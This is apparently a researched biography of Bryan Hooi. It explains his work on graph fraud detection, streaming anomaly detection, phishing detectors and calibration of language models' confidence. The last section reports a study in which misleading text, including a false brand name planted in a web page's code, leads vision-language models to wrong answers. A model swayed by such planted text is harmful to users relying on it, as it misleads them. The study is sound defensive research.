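# Bryan Hooi: from graph mining at Carnegie Mellon to trustworthy machine learning at the National University of Singapore

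## Education and fraud detection research at Carnegie Mellon, to 2019

Bryan Hooi is a computer scientist who first worked on finding fraud and faults in large datasets and has since turned to the reliability of machine learning models. Hooi has taught at the National University of Singapore (NUS) since 2019. In September 2026, the NUS staff page *Bryan HOOI Kuen-Yew* listed Hooi as an assistant professor in the computer science department. It also listed a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science, both from Stanford University in 2014, and a doctorate in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2019.

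Hooi's doctoral adviser was Christos Faloutsos, according to Hooi's personal web page. Most of Hooi's early papers came out of Faloutsos's research group, which specialises in graph mining, the search for patterns in networks.

A graph here is a set of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). On a shopping site, the nodes are users and products, and links join users to the products they have reviewed. On Twitter, links run from followers to the accounts they follow. Anomaly detection means finding the few records, users or moments in a dataset that differ from normal behaviour. Graphs are well suited to detecting fraud because a paid reviewer can copy the wording of honest reviews, but every fake review still adds a link. If a few hundred accounts work for the same few hundred clients, their part of the graph becomes much denser with links than its surroundings.

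Accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection because, if one account in a thousand is fraudulent, a detector that flags nobody is right 99.9% of the time. Hooi's papers mostly use the F1 score, or F-measure, instead. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly bad) and recall (the share of bad items that the detector flags). Suppose a site has 100 fraudsters and a detector flags 50 accounts, 40 of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4, and F1 is 0.53. This is below the ordinary average of 0.6 because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower number.

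### The thesis

Hooi's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection in Graphs and Time Series* (2019), divides the problem by type of data. It starts with static graphs, where the only information is who links to whom. For these, Hooi developed a probabilistic measure of how surprising a dense group is, without the usual simplifying assumption that all links are equally likely. Hooi then developed a method that fraudsters cannot evade by manipulating their own features. This method improved F1 by up to 70% over comparable ones.

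The next part covers time series, which are measurements or events ordered by time. The data include product ratings, power grid readings (which Hooi modelled with the physics of electrical circuits) and streams of records that mix numbers with categories. The gain in F1 on the mixed records was 61%. *BIRDNEST* (2015), an early example of the ratings work, presents an algorithm that flags users whose star ratings, or the timing of those ratings, differ too much from the norm.

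The last part of the thesis combines the two and deals with sensors arranged on a graph, such as speed detectors on a road network or voltage sensors on a power grid. Hooi presents methods for detecting a traffic accident or a failed power line, and for choosing where to put new sensors. Better placement raised the F1 score for detecting failed components by 59% or more. Each of these percentages is a gain over the rival methods in its own experiment, so they can't be used to rank the parts of the thesis.

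### FRAUDAR

The best-known result in the thesis is FRAUDAR, which won the best paper award in the research track of KDD 2016, a leading data mining conference. It is designed to catch fraudsters who use camouflage, meaning links that fraudulent accounts add to ordinary, popular items to look honest. For example, a fake follower might also follow some famous singers. Detection is harder still when a fraudster has hijacked a real person's account, because the honest-looking links are real. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) pointed out that existing detectors, including Faloutsos's own NetProbe, searched for dense patches but did not account for camouflage.

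They assumed a strong opponent who knows the whole graph and exactly how the detector works. This opponent can link the fake accounts to anything but cannot easily make honest people review a client's product, and the method relies on that difference.

**The score.** Take any set S of users and products. Its score is

g(S) = f(S) / |S|

where |S| is the number of nodes in the set and f(S) is the total weight of the links inside it. (The general formula also lets an analyst add a suspicion value for each node, for instance from other evidence about an account. The experiments set these to zero.) Dividing by the number of nodes is a compromise. If the score were the share of possible links that are present, one user with one review would score a perfect 100%. If it were the total weight alone, adding more of the graph could never hurt.

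A link to a product with d reviews has weight 1/log(d + 5), so links to popular products count for less. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, the longer journal version, that without this weighting the densest sets would probably consist of very popular items and their fans. The weighting also reflects that a product with 100 reviews, all from one tight group, is more suspicious than a product with 1,000 reviews of which 100 come from that group.

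The logarithm is a rule of thumb they took from the weighting of common words in text search. They avoided the more obvious weight 1/d because it would make the only review of an obscure product count as much as all the reviews of a bestseller together, and the search for fraud would turn up products with single reviews. The 5 keeps the weight from varying too much when d is very small.

For example, if four fake users each review the same four products and nobody else reviews them, there are 16 links among 8 nodes. Each product has 4 reviews, so each link weighs 1/ln(9), or 0.455. The total weight is 7.28, and dividing it by the 8 nodes gives a score of 0.91.

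Now the four users try to hide by also reviewing a bestseller that has 1,000 honest reviews. The new links lead outside the group, so they add nothing to its total. They also don't change the weight of the 16 links inside it, which depends only on how many reviews the four client products have, so the score is still 0.91. This is the entire proof that camouflage does not help, and it works for any weight that depends only on the product's number of reviews.

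The proof would fail if the weight depended on the user's number of reviews. If each fake user then posted 100 reviews elsewhere, the weight of every link would drop to 1/ln(109), or 0.213, and the group's score would fall from 0.91 to 0.43. Even under FRAUDAR's own rule, four honest reviews for each of the four client products would lower the score from 0.91 to 0.78. The proof covers only links that the fraudsters' accounts send out, so it doesn't show what happens when a client product really is popular.

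**The search.** Checking every possible set is out of the question, so FRAUDAR works by elimination:

1. Start with all users and products.
2. Remove the node whose links to the remaining nodes have the smallest total weight.
3. Update the totals of that node's neighbours and repeat until nothing is left.
4. Of all the sets along the way, return the one with the highest score.

In the example, suppose that each of the bestseller's honest reviewers has written only that one review. Each reviewer then has a total of only 0.145, so the algorithm removes them first. This leaves the bestseller with its four fake reviews, which total 0.58, while every other node has at least 1.82. The algorithm removes the bestseller next, which raises the score from 0.87 to 0.91. Any further removal lowers the score, so the algorithm returns exactly the four fake users and their four clients. With unweighted links,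 the bestseller would have stayed in, because 20 links among 9 nodes give a higher average per node than 16 among 8.

Removing a node affects only its neighbours, which keeps the running time close to proportional to the number of links.

The set that FRAUDAR returns always scores at least half as high as the best possible set. The proof extends earlier work by the computer scientist Moses Charikar. If the best possible score is g*, every node's links in the best set must total at least g*, since otherwise dropping that node would raise the average. Just before the algorithm first removes a member of the best set, that member still has a total of at least g*. The algorithm always removes the node with the lowest total, so every other remaining node also has at least g*. Adding up these totals counts each link twice, so the remaining set scores at least g*/2. The algorithm returns the highest-scoring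 set it finds, so its result scores at least that much.

Hooi and colleagues used this to derive an upper limit on the amount of fraud that could go undetected. On a graph of TripAdvisor reviews, 50 fake accounts promoting between 100 and 1,000 products would have to create less than 2% of the possible links between those accounts and products to avoid detection. For 100 products, that means fewer than 100 reviews, or about two per account. The calculation assumes that at least half of the reviews for each of these products are fake.

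Still, the guarantee is about a group's score, not whether its members are fraudsters. A dense group of honest enthusiasts can outscore a loose ring of fraudsters, and FRAUDAR would then return the enthusiasts. In the 2017 version, Hooi and colleagues showed that if the densest purely fraudulent set scores more than twice as high as the densest purely honest one, the result must contain at least one fraudster, but not necessarily the whole ring. How easy fraud is to find in a graph depends mostly on how dense its honest groups are.

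To measure FRAUDAR's accuracy on known fraud, the team planted 200 fake users and 200 fraudulent products in a sample of Amazon reviews with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They tested four attacks: no camouflage, camouflage links to random products, camouflage links mostly to popular products, and hijacked accounts. FRAUDAR's F1 for finding the fake users was above 0.95 in all four once the planted group had at least 4% of its possible links. The rival method, SPOKEN, reached its best score of 0.9 only without camouflage and when the group had more than 6% of its possible links.

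The team was surprised that camouflage aimed at popular products was the easiest to catch. The extra links were so concentrated on a few bestsellers that the fake users and the bestsellers formed a dense set. FRAUDAR returned the whole set, which caught the fake users but also wrongly flagged a few products. FRAUDAR also performed fairly well when the team added honest reviews of the fraudulent products at half the density of the fake reviews, a case the proof does not cover. However, the researchers designed these attacks themselves and tested them on a small sample.

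The larger test of FRAUDAR used a copy of Twitter's follower graph from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. FRAUDAR returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible links present. No list of known fraudsters existed, so the team drew 125 accounts at random from each side of the block and judged them by hand. They mixed in two control groups of 100 accounts from outside the block and did not tell the labellers which group each account came from. The labellers looked only at profiles and tweets, which the algorithm had not used.

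| Group | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
| Followed accounts in the block | 40% |
| Control group with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Control group chosen at random | 12% |

The second, more specific check looked for tweets advertising TweepMe or TweeterGetter, two services that sell followers. Among the sampled followers, 41% had posted such tweets, as had 26% of the accounts they followed. The control groups had almost none. Excluding accounts whose tweets were no longer available raises the figures to 62% and 42%. According to the paper's summary, a majority of the detected accounts had such tweets, but this is true only with that exclusion, since the share over the whole sample was about a third.

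The block was plainly abnormal, and many of its members had gone unpunished for seven years. But a fair number of the accounts showed no sign of fraud that a person could find, so a platform that suspended the entire block on this evidence would probably have suspended some honest users. Spice (2016), reporting the award for the university in *CMU Algorithm Detects Online Fraudsters*, quoted Faloutsos as cautioning, "We're not identifying anything criminal here." The team published the code so that platforms could use it.

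### Power grids, and the people involved

GridWatch extended the search for anomalies to electricity networks, where failures usually come from storms or worn parts and sensors are too expensive to put everywhere. Hooi, Eswaran and colleagues (2019), in *GridWatch*, simulated thousands of power line failures and counted how many a given set of sensors would detect. Their algorithm adds one sensor at a time, choosing the one that catches the most failures not yet covered. Because a sensor adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one, a classic theorem guarantees at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best achievable count. On simulations of two European high-voltage networks, with 2,869 and 9,241 nodes, this placement gave F1 scores 59% to 62% higher than rival ways of choosing sites. The detector looks for sudden changes in power on the lines around each sensor, and with randomly placed sensors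 it beat general-purpose detectors by 133% to 383%. These relative gains reflect the general methods' poor results as much as GridWatch's own performance, which was an F1 of 0.67 with 50 sensors on the smaller network. The paper was runner-up for best student data mining paper at ECML-PKDD 2018, a European machine learning conference.

Hooi worked with several of the same people through these years. Hyun Ah Song was second author of FRAUDAR, worked on GridWatch and led an earlier paper on forecasting power grid data. Dhivya Eswaran was second author of GridWatch, and three electrical engineers at Carnegie Mellon, Amritanshu Pandey, Marko Jereminov and Larry Pileggi, also worked on it. Kijung Shin, another of Faloutsos's students, was the most frequent of these co-authors. The *Hooi, Bryan* page of ML Anthology, a publication index, lists six papers by the two between 2016 and 2020, starting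 with M-Zoom, which searches for dense blocks in data with more than two dimensions, such as user, product and time. The same index lists four papers by Hooi and Shenghua Liu from 2017 to 2020. The first, BeatLex, summarises and forecasts time series by finding patterns that repeat.

FRAUDAR also ignores time. It treats a thousand reviews posted in one night the same as a thousand posted over ten years. Hooi and colleagues ended the 2017 version of the paper by naming this as a problem for future work, since fraudulent groups tend to appear in short bursts.

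## Anomaly and fraud detection with students in Singapore, from 2019

Hooi joined the NUS computer science department as an assistant professor on 1 July 2019, according to an August announcement by NUS Computing (2019). Hooi's personal web page also lists a post in the university's Institute of Data Science. In January 2024, Hooi was one of 20 members of the School of Computing to receive a Faculty Teaching Excellence Award, according to NUS Computing's *Faculty members honoured with Teaching Excellence Awards* (2024).

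Much of the research now came from students. Hooi supervised Siddharth Bhatia's doctoral thesis, *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2022), and Bhatia's acknowledgments describe him as "incredibly enthusiastic and energetic, even before a conference deadline." Six other researchers published repeatedly with Hooi, though co-authorship alone doesn't establish who supervised them. The early work was on graphs and sensors, and the later work is mostly on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in words. The years below are those of each researcher's first joint paper with Hooi listed in ML Anthology.

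| Researcher | First joint paper | Main subjects of the joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Siddharth Bhatia | 2020 | Anomalies in streams of data |
| Yiwei Wang | 2020 | Neural networks for graphs |
| Ailin Deng | 2021 | Sensor faults, then the reliability of image and vision-language models |
| Miao Xiong | 2022 | Whether a model's confidence can be trusted |
| Jiaying Wu | 2022 | Rumours and fake news |
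| Xiaoxin He | 2023 | Combining graphs with LLMs |
| Yue Liu | 2025 | Attacks on LLMs and defences against them |

### MIDAS: catching bursts as they happen

FRAUDAR did not take time into account. *MIDAS* (Bhatia, Hooi et al., 2019) dealt with graphs whose links arrive one after another, such as connections between computers. Bhatia and Hooi wrote the paper with Minji Yoon, and with Kijung Shin and Christos Faloutsos, whom Hooi knew from Carnegie Mellon. It appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020.

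MIDAS scores each link as it arrives, without storing all the earlier ones. It looks for microclusters, which are sudden groups of very similar links. The standard example is a denial of service attack, in which attackers flood a machine with connections. Earlier streaming methods looked for individually surprising links, so they could miss a flood of ordinary-looking connections.

MIDAS counts the links between each pair of computers with a count-min sketch, a fixed-size grid of counters, because exact counts would need more memory as new pairs appeared. Each row has its own hash function, a rule that assigns every pair to one counter in that row. A new link adds one to the pair's counter in each row. Different pairs sometimes share a counter, so a counter can be too high but never too low, and the smallest of a pair's counters is the best estimate. In the experiments, each sketch had two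 rows of 2,719 counters for a stream of 4.5 million links.

MIDAS keeps two such counts for each pair. The total s covers all links so far. The current count a covers only the present time step, for example this minute, and goes back to zero when the next one begins. After t time steps, the score of a new link is

(a − s/t)² · t² / (s(t − 1))

This is the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far counts depart from their expected values. The expected values here assume that links keep arriving at the same average rate. Suppose a pair has exchanged 20 links over 10 minutes, 11 of them in the current minute. At a steady rate, 2 would have come in the current minute and 18 before it. Both counts are off by 9, so the score is 81/2 + 81/18 = 45. If 2 of the 20 links had come in the current minute, the score would be 0.

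A user who wants a false alarm rate of at most 1% can set the threshold at 7.88. Bhatia and colleagues prove that this works if the formula also subtracts an allowance for errors in the sketch. However, the proof assumes that scores for normal traffic follow a chi-squared distribution, which they won't if the traffic normally comes in bursts. Even a 1% rate could mean 45,000 false alarms in 4.5 million normal links.

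The test also works better on a finished time step than on one in progress, because the formula squares the difference, so a count that is still low looks as suspicious as one that is too high. If a pair has exchanged ten links in each of nine minutes, the first link of the tenth minute scores about 8, slightly above the threshold.

A variant called MIDAS-R also counts all the links of each computer, which helps when one computer suddenly contacts many others. It halves the current counts at the end of each time step instead of clearing them, so links from an attack spread over several steps still accumulate. The final score is the highest of the pair's score and the two computers' individual scores.

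The main test used DARPA, a set of 4.5 million network connections from 1998 with labelled attacks. Bhatia and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal connection (random guessing gives 0.5). MIDAS reached 0.91 and MIDAS-R 0.95, against 0.64 for SedanSpot, a 2018 method by Dhivya Eswaran and Faloutsos. MIDAS took 0.13 seconds, excluding the time to read the data, and SedanSpot took 84 seconds.

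MIDAS is impressively fast because it does so little work for each link. Its accuracy is harder to interpret, because 60.1% of the connections in DARPA are attacks, whereas the usual problem is to find a few bad records among many good ones. DARPA was also the only dataset in the paper with a label for every link.

Bhatia's thesis adds two newer datasets of network attacks and two more rival methods. The best version of MIDAS on each of the three datasets scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, while the best rival on each scored 0.85, 0.80 and 0.76.

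The thesis also describes a weakness that Bhatia calls poisoning. The links in an attack are added to the total s, so a long attack gradually starts to look normal. If the pair in the first example keeps exchanging 11 links a minute, its score falls from 45 to 26 in the next minute and to 18 in the minute after that. By the sixth minute of the attack, the score is 7.7, which is below the 1% threshold.

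MIDAS-F, a later version, waits until a time step ends before adding that step's links to the total. It adds them only if their latest score is below a limit that the user sets. Otherwise it adds the average of the earlier steps, so the attack doesn't change the expected rate. However, a large but harmless change, such as a new backup server, could also be left out of the average and keep setting off alarms.

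Bhatia later extended the approach with Hooi and others. MStream, a finalist for the best paper award at the 2021 Web Conference, handles records with many features, such as the protocol and average packet size of a connection. MemStream (2022) handles data in which normal behaviour changes over time. By late 2022, the projects had more than 900 stars on GitHub, and MIDAS had been implemented in eight programming languages.

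### A graph of sensors

In a water treatment plant, dozens of sensors report at once, and an attack may show only in how their readings fit together. Hooi's GridWatch had used the known layout of a power grid. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, dealt with the case where nobody has supplied a map of which sensors affect which. Their method, the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), learns one from data recorded during normal operation:

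1. Give each sensor a list of 64 or 128 numbers, random at first. Training adjusts the lists so that sensors that behave alike have similar ones.
2. Link each sensor to the 15 or 30 others with the most similar lists.
3. Forecast each sensor's next reading from its own last five readings and those of its neighbours. The model computes weights, called attention, that determine how much each neighbour counts.
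4. Compare each forecast with the actual reading, and raise an alarm if any sensor is far enough off.

Some sensors are much harder to forecast than others, so GDN can't compare their raw errors. It takes the size of each error, subtracts that sensor's median error, and divides by the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of its errors. If a sensor's errors have a median of 0.2 and an interquartile range of 0.1, an error of 0.9 scores 7. The score for the whole plant is the highest score of any sensor, because an attack may affect only one. GDN smooths this score over time and raises an alarm when it exceeds the highest value on a separate validation set.

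In one case, attackers fed false readings to a flow meter but kept them within its normal range, so a simple limit on that meter would not have caught the attack. GDN had learned that the flow rises as the valve controlling it opens. When the false flow readings rose, it forecast that the valve would open, but the valve did not move. The valve therefore had the highest anomaly score, but the meter was among its neighbours with the largest weights in the graph, which could have led an engineer to the cause.

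Deng and Hooi tested GDN on SWaT and WADI, two datasets from small working models of water systems in Singapore. Each covers two weeks of normal operation followed by several days with staged attacks. SWaT has 51 sensors and WADI has 127. GDN's F1 was 0.81 on SWaT and 0.57 on WADI, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.77 and 0.37. GDN's alarms were almost always right, with a precision of 99% and 98%. But its recall on WADI was only 40%, so it failed to flag more than half of the time under attack. Without the attention weights, F1 fell to 0.68 and 0.48.

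These were strong results in 2021, but they have not aged well. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of the whole field, compared GDN and similar models with much simpler methods. One of these was principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises all the sensors by a smaller number of weighted sums and flags the moments that the summary reproduces badly. PCA scored 0.83 on SWaT, against 0.81 for GDN. On a version of WADI with 112 sensors it scored 0.66 against 0.57, and on the full set 0.50 against 0.35. (Sarfraz and colleagues say that GDN's original result was for 112 sensors, although Deng and Hooi's own table lists 127.)

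PCA was also a baseline in the 2021 paper, where its F1 on SWaT was just 0.23. A detector that flagged every moment would score about the same, since 12% of the test data is under attack. Deng and Hooi took some of their comparison figures from an earlier paper, and much of GDN's apparent lead over PCA probably came from a badly tuned PCA.

In their 2024 comparison, Sarfraz and colleagues chose each method's alarm threshold using the test data, which inflates every method's score. Many papers in the field do the same. The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't depend on a single threshold, and by that measure GDN was slightly ahead of PCA on SWaT (0.76 to 0.74) but behind it on WADI (0.52 to 0.57).

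Sarfraz and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate GDN, and it scored 0.81 on SWaT and 0.54 on WADI, nearly the same as GDN itself. GDN's graph may still help an engineer trace an alarm, but the results on these two datasets give little sign that detecting the attacks requires the graph.

Deng and Hooi avoided the worst practice that Sarfraz and colleagues criticise, counting a whole attack as detected once a method has flagged a single moment of it. Under that rule, random guessing scores 0.96 on SWaT. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) used a stricter rule, scoring methods on how well their alarms matched the full periods of attack, and GDN's F1 on SWaT dropped to 0.11. That was still second among the eight methods with results, and the best had 0.13.

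The data is partly to blame. Sarfraz and colleagues call SWaT flawed and unreliable and want researchers to stop using it as a benchmark, but *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) still reports results on both SWaT and WADI.

### Phishing pages and language models

Hooi also continued to work on fraud in graphs, including with Shenghua Liu on a 2020 method for spotting money laundering. The work on phishing instead started from the content of a web page. A phishing page imitates a bank or another brand so that visitors will type in their passwords.

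The leading way to detect such pages is to compare them with known brands. A detector identifies the brand a page displays, usually from the logo, and then checks whether the web address belongs to that brand. If a page looks like PayPal but its address isn't one of PayPal's, the detector classifies it as phishing. Like FRAUDAR, this method relies on something the fraudster can't easily give up, in this case the page's resemblance to the brand. The page needs that resemblance to fool people, and it almost never has the brand's real address.

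The list of brands is the weak point. Two earlier tools, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, relied on a hand-compiled list of 277 brands. A third, DynaPhish, looks up unfamiliar logos with Google while it checks a page, which took an average of 10.6 seconds per page.

In *KnowPhish*, published at the USENIX Security conference, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a much longer list in advance. Three of them worked at NCS, a Singapore technology services company. The team first compared two collections of phishing pages gathered about three years apart. Of the 391 brands that the newer pages imitated, only 118 also appeared in the older collection. But the industries had hardly changed, and banks, postal services and telecoms companies were common in both. So the team searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for companies in those industries and collected the names, logos and web addresses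 of about 20,000 brands.

KnowPhish's second addition handles pages without a recognisable logo. An LLM reads the page's code and web address and names the brand the page appears to belong to. The detector looks this name up among the known names and abbreviations of each brand, then checks the address as before.

The longer list improved several existing detectors without changing how they work. With detectors that look only at images, it was at least 30 times faster than DynaPhish. Li and colleagues tested it on 10,000 pages, half of them phishing, and on another 10,000 from six months of web traffic in Singapore. Adding the LLM allowed the system to catch many more phishing pages.

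The detector will pass a page as harmless if the page imitates a brand that isn't among the 20,000 on its list, such as a small local shop. It also detects only scam pages that pose as a brand to collect login details.

*PhishAgent* (2024), which appeared at AAAI in 2025, addresses these gaps by adding online search to the stored list. Tri Cao was its first author, and Nay Oo, one of the NCS researchers behind KnowPhish, was a co-author. According to *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (2025), a paper on a competing system, PhishAgent takes in a page's code, screenshot and address together, looks for the brand both offline and online, and uses a large model to make the decision.

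According to the same account, PhishAgent outperformed Phishpedia on the same data, but its performance dropped sharply when its developers removed the online search. The stored list alone was evidently not enough, so the detector's performance also depends on the quality of its live search results. Li, Hooi and several NCS researchers have since addressed the practical side of running such detectors in PhishIntel, a 2025 paper listed in dblp's *Bryan Hooi*.

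## When a model's confidence can be trusted, 2022 to 2025

From 2022, Hooi and several students also worked on identifying which of a machine learning model's answers are likely to be wrong. This problem overlaps with anomaly detection, because models tend to be less reliable on unusual inputs. Ailin Deng, who had built the sensor method GDN, worked on both problems.

Many models attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers estimate it by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

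Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. The groups are equally large, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.125.

A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. A model that guesses coin flips and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. To measure that separation, the group's papers use AUC, the measure from the MIDAS tests. Here AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

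### Overconfidence on unusual inputs

Errors in confidence can also cancel out. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on every input. Half the inputs are typical, and it gets 90% of them right. The other half are unusual, and it gets 50% right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero, although its confidence is 20 points too low on typical inputs and 20 points too high on unusual ones.

Xiong, Deng and colleagues found that most image classifiers have a problem of this kind, and presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023). They measured how typical an image is by taking the model's internal description of it (a list of numbers) and computing the average distance to the ten most similar images in a validation set, which is data held back from training. An image far from its neighbours has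 low proximity.

They tested 504 public models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared each model's accuracy on typical and unusual images for which its confidence was similar. If the confidence were equally trustworthy for both, accuracy would be the same. The difference was statistically significant in over 80% of the models, and accuracy was generally lower on the unusual images. Temperature scaling, a popular fix that adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number, barely helped.

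Overfitting to the training data is a likely cause. Accuracy on the most unusual images was 32 percentage points lower in the validation set than in the training set, compared with a drop of 0.6 points for the most typical images.

The team's correction, ProCal, takes proximity into account. One version sorts the validation answers into groups by both confidence and proximity, then adjusts each new answer according to its group:

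new confidence = old confidence + ½ × (group's accuracy − group's average confidence)

If a group has an average confidence of 0.90 but an accuracy of 0.70, an answer in that group with confidence 0.92 is corrected to 0.82. The correction subtracts only half the gap because the accuracy of a small group is a noisy estimate.

The other version uses Bayes' rule. It estimates how common each combination of confidence and proximity is among right answers and among wrong ones. If 80% of answers are right, but a combination is four times as common among the wrong ones, the new confidence is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 4), or 50%.

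On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which many species are rare, ProCal cut one model's ECE from 0.049 to 0.008, while temperature scaling alone cut it to 0.020. But on a language task where the test data came from a different domain, adding ProCal to isotonic regression, an older method, raised the ECE from 0.009 to 0.014. ProCal also works only for models that choose from a fixed list of classes, so it can't be used on an LLM's free-form answers.

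### Asking a language model how sure it is

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities measure how well a token fits the text before it, not whether the statement is true. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023, published at ICLR in 2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word fits but the claim is false. Commercial models also often hide these probabilities, so the team studied what users can learn from the text alone.

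They compared five ways of asking:

- Ask for an answer and a confidence.
- Ask the model to reason step by step first.
- Show the model its answer in a separate chat and ask how likely it is to be correct.
- Ask for a confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiply them. Five steps at 95% each give 77%.
- Ask for several best guesses, with a probability for each.

They also asked the model the same question several times and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of its confidence. To vary the answers, they relied on the model's randomness, reworded the question, or added a misleading hint.

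The tests covered five models and eight datasets, including school mathematics, common sense and professional law. With the plain question, the models mostly reported confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.46 for Vicuna, 0.44 for LLaMA 2, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4's average AUC was only 0.63.

Better prompts reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), but sometimes only because the model got more answers right. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on the mathematics questions, it reached 93.6% accuracy and reported 100% confidence every time. The ECE was therefore just 0.064, even though the confidence scores could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

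Repeating the question worked better. Using agreement among five answers from GPT-3.5 raised the AUC on the mathematics questions from 0.55 to 0.93, although on professional law it reached only 0.66. This method requires five times as many calls to the model. These results are for models from 2023, which are now several generations old.

### Training a model to report its confidence truthfully

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) changes the model instead of the question, by training LLMs with a new loss, the penalty that training minimizes. (The first author is Yibo Li, not the Li who led KnowPhish.) Earlier training methods first had to estimate how confident the model should be, for instance by sampling many answers to each question. ConfTuner needs only one answer per question and whether it was right.

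The model answers a question and then gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Just before it writes that number, it has a probability qᵢ for each possible value i. The loss is

qᵢ · (y − i/100)², added up over all i from 0 to 100

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is a form of the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950.

Suppose that a model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it reports 90%, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 when it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is wrong. The average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it reports 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, with a true accuracy of a and a reported confidence of p, the average penalty is

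a(1 − a) + (p − a)²

The model's report affects only the second term, which is zero when p equals a. Reporting 50% therefore carries the same penalty as reporting 90%, 0.25.

The squaring is essential because training on the plain distance between p and y would reward overconfidence. A model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% confidence, but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

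Li and colleagues trained three small open models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other datasets. The table gives the average ECE over all five datasets and includes LACIE, the best rival method on this measure, for comparison.

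| Model | Before training | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Average AUC rose from between 0.52 and 0.62 to between 0.67 and 0.69. ConfTuner wasn't the best method on every dataset, and Qwen remained badly overconfident on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.42. The proof shows that the truthful report has the lowest penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that report. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model's design and the course of training.

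The trained Llama model could also estimate confidence in the answers of GPT-4o, a much larger model that the team couldn't retrain. Its estimates had an average ECE of 0.10, against 0.16 for GPT-4o's own. Confidence estimates can also save money by sending only the answers with the lowest confidence to a stronger model. Accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher when GPT-4o revised answers chosen by ConfTuner's confidence than when it revised the same number chosen by the untrained model's.

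### When the text contradicts the picture

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. In *Words or Vision*, a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten such models follow the image or the text when the two disagree.

They took 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of web pages. They then added one of three texts: a description that supports the right answer, a similar one that supports a wrong answer, or an unrelated passage (from Wikipedia for most tasks). The misleading description for a photograph of a red bus, for example, might mention a blue bus. They warned the models in the instructions that the text could contain errors.

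The table shows results for the photographs. Text preference covers only questions where the model's answer from the text alone differs from its answer from the image alone. It is the percentage of final answers that match the text answer, out of all final answers that match either one.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with false text | Text preference with false text |
|---|---|---|---|
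| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |

A model's accuracy on ordinary tests did not reliably predict how well it resisted false text. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest accuracy without added text but lost 35 points when false text was added. Its text preference was fairly low, but that measure understates the loss because it leaves out answers that match neither the image nor the text.

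The web pages came from the group's phishing research, and the models had to name each page's brand. Putting a false brand name in the page's code, which a scammer can easily do, cut the accuracy of one open model, Molmo-7B-D, from 87% to 41% but did not affect GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet.

Telling the model to focus on the image made little difference. Extra training on 1,000 examples, some with matching, false or irrelevant text, worked much better. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs with false text rose from 29% to 71%, while its accuracy without added text fell by two points. The training helped little with mathematical figures. Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because these models learn from far more plain text than text paired with images. Their supporting theorem depends on simplifying assumptions, and they didn't test the explanation by training models from scratch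 on different mixes of the two.

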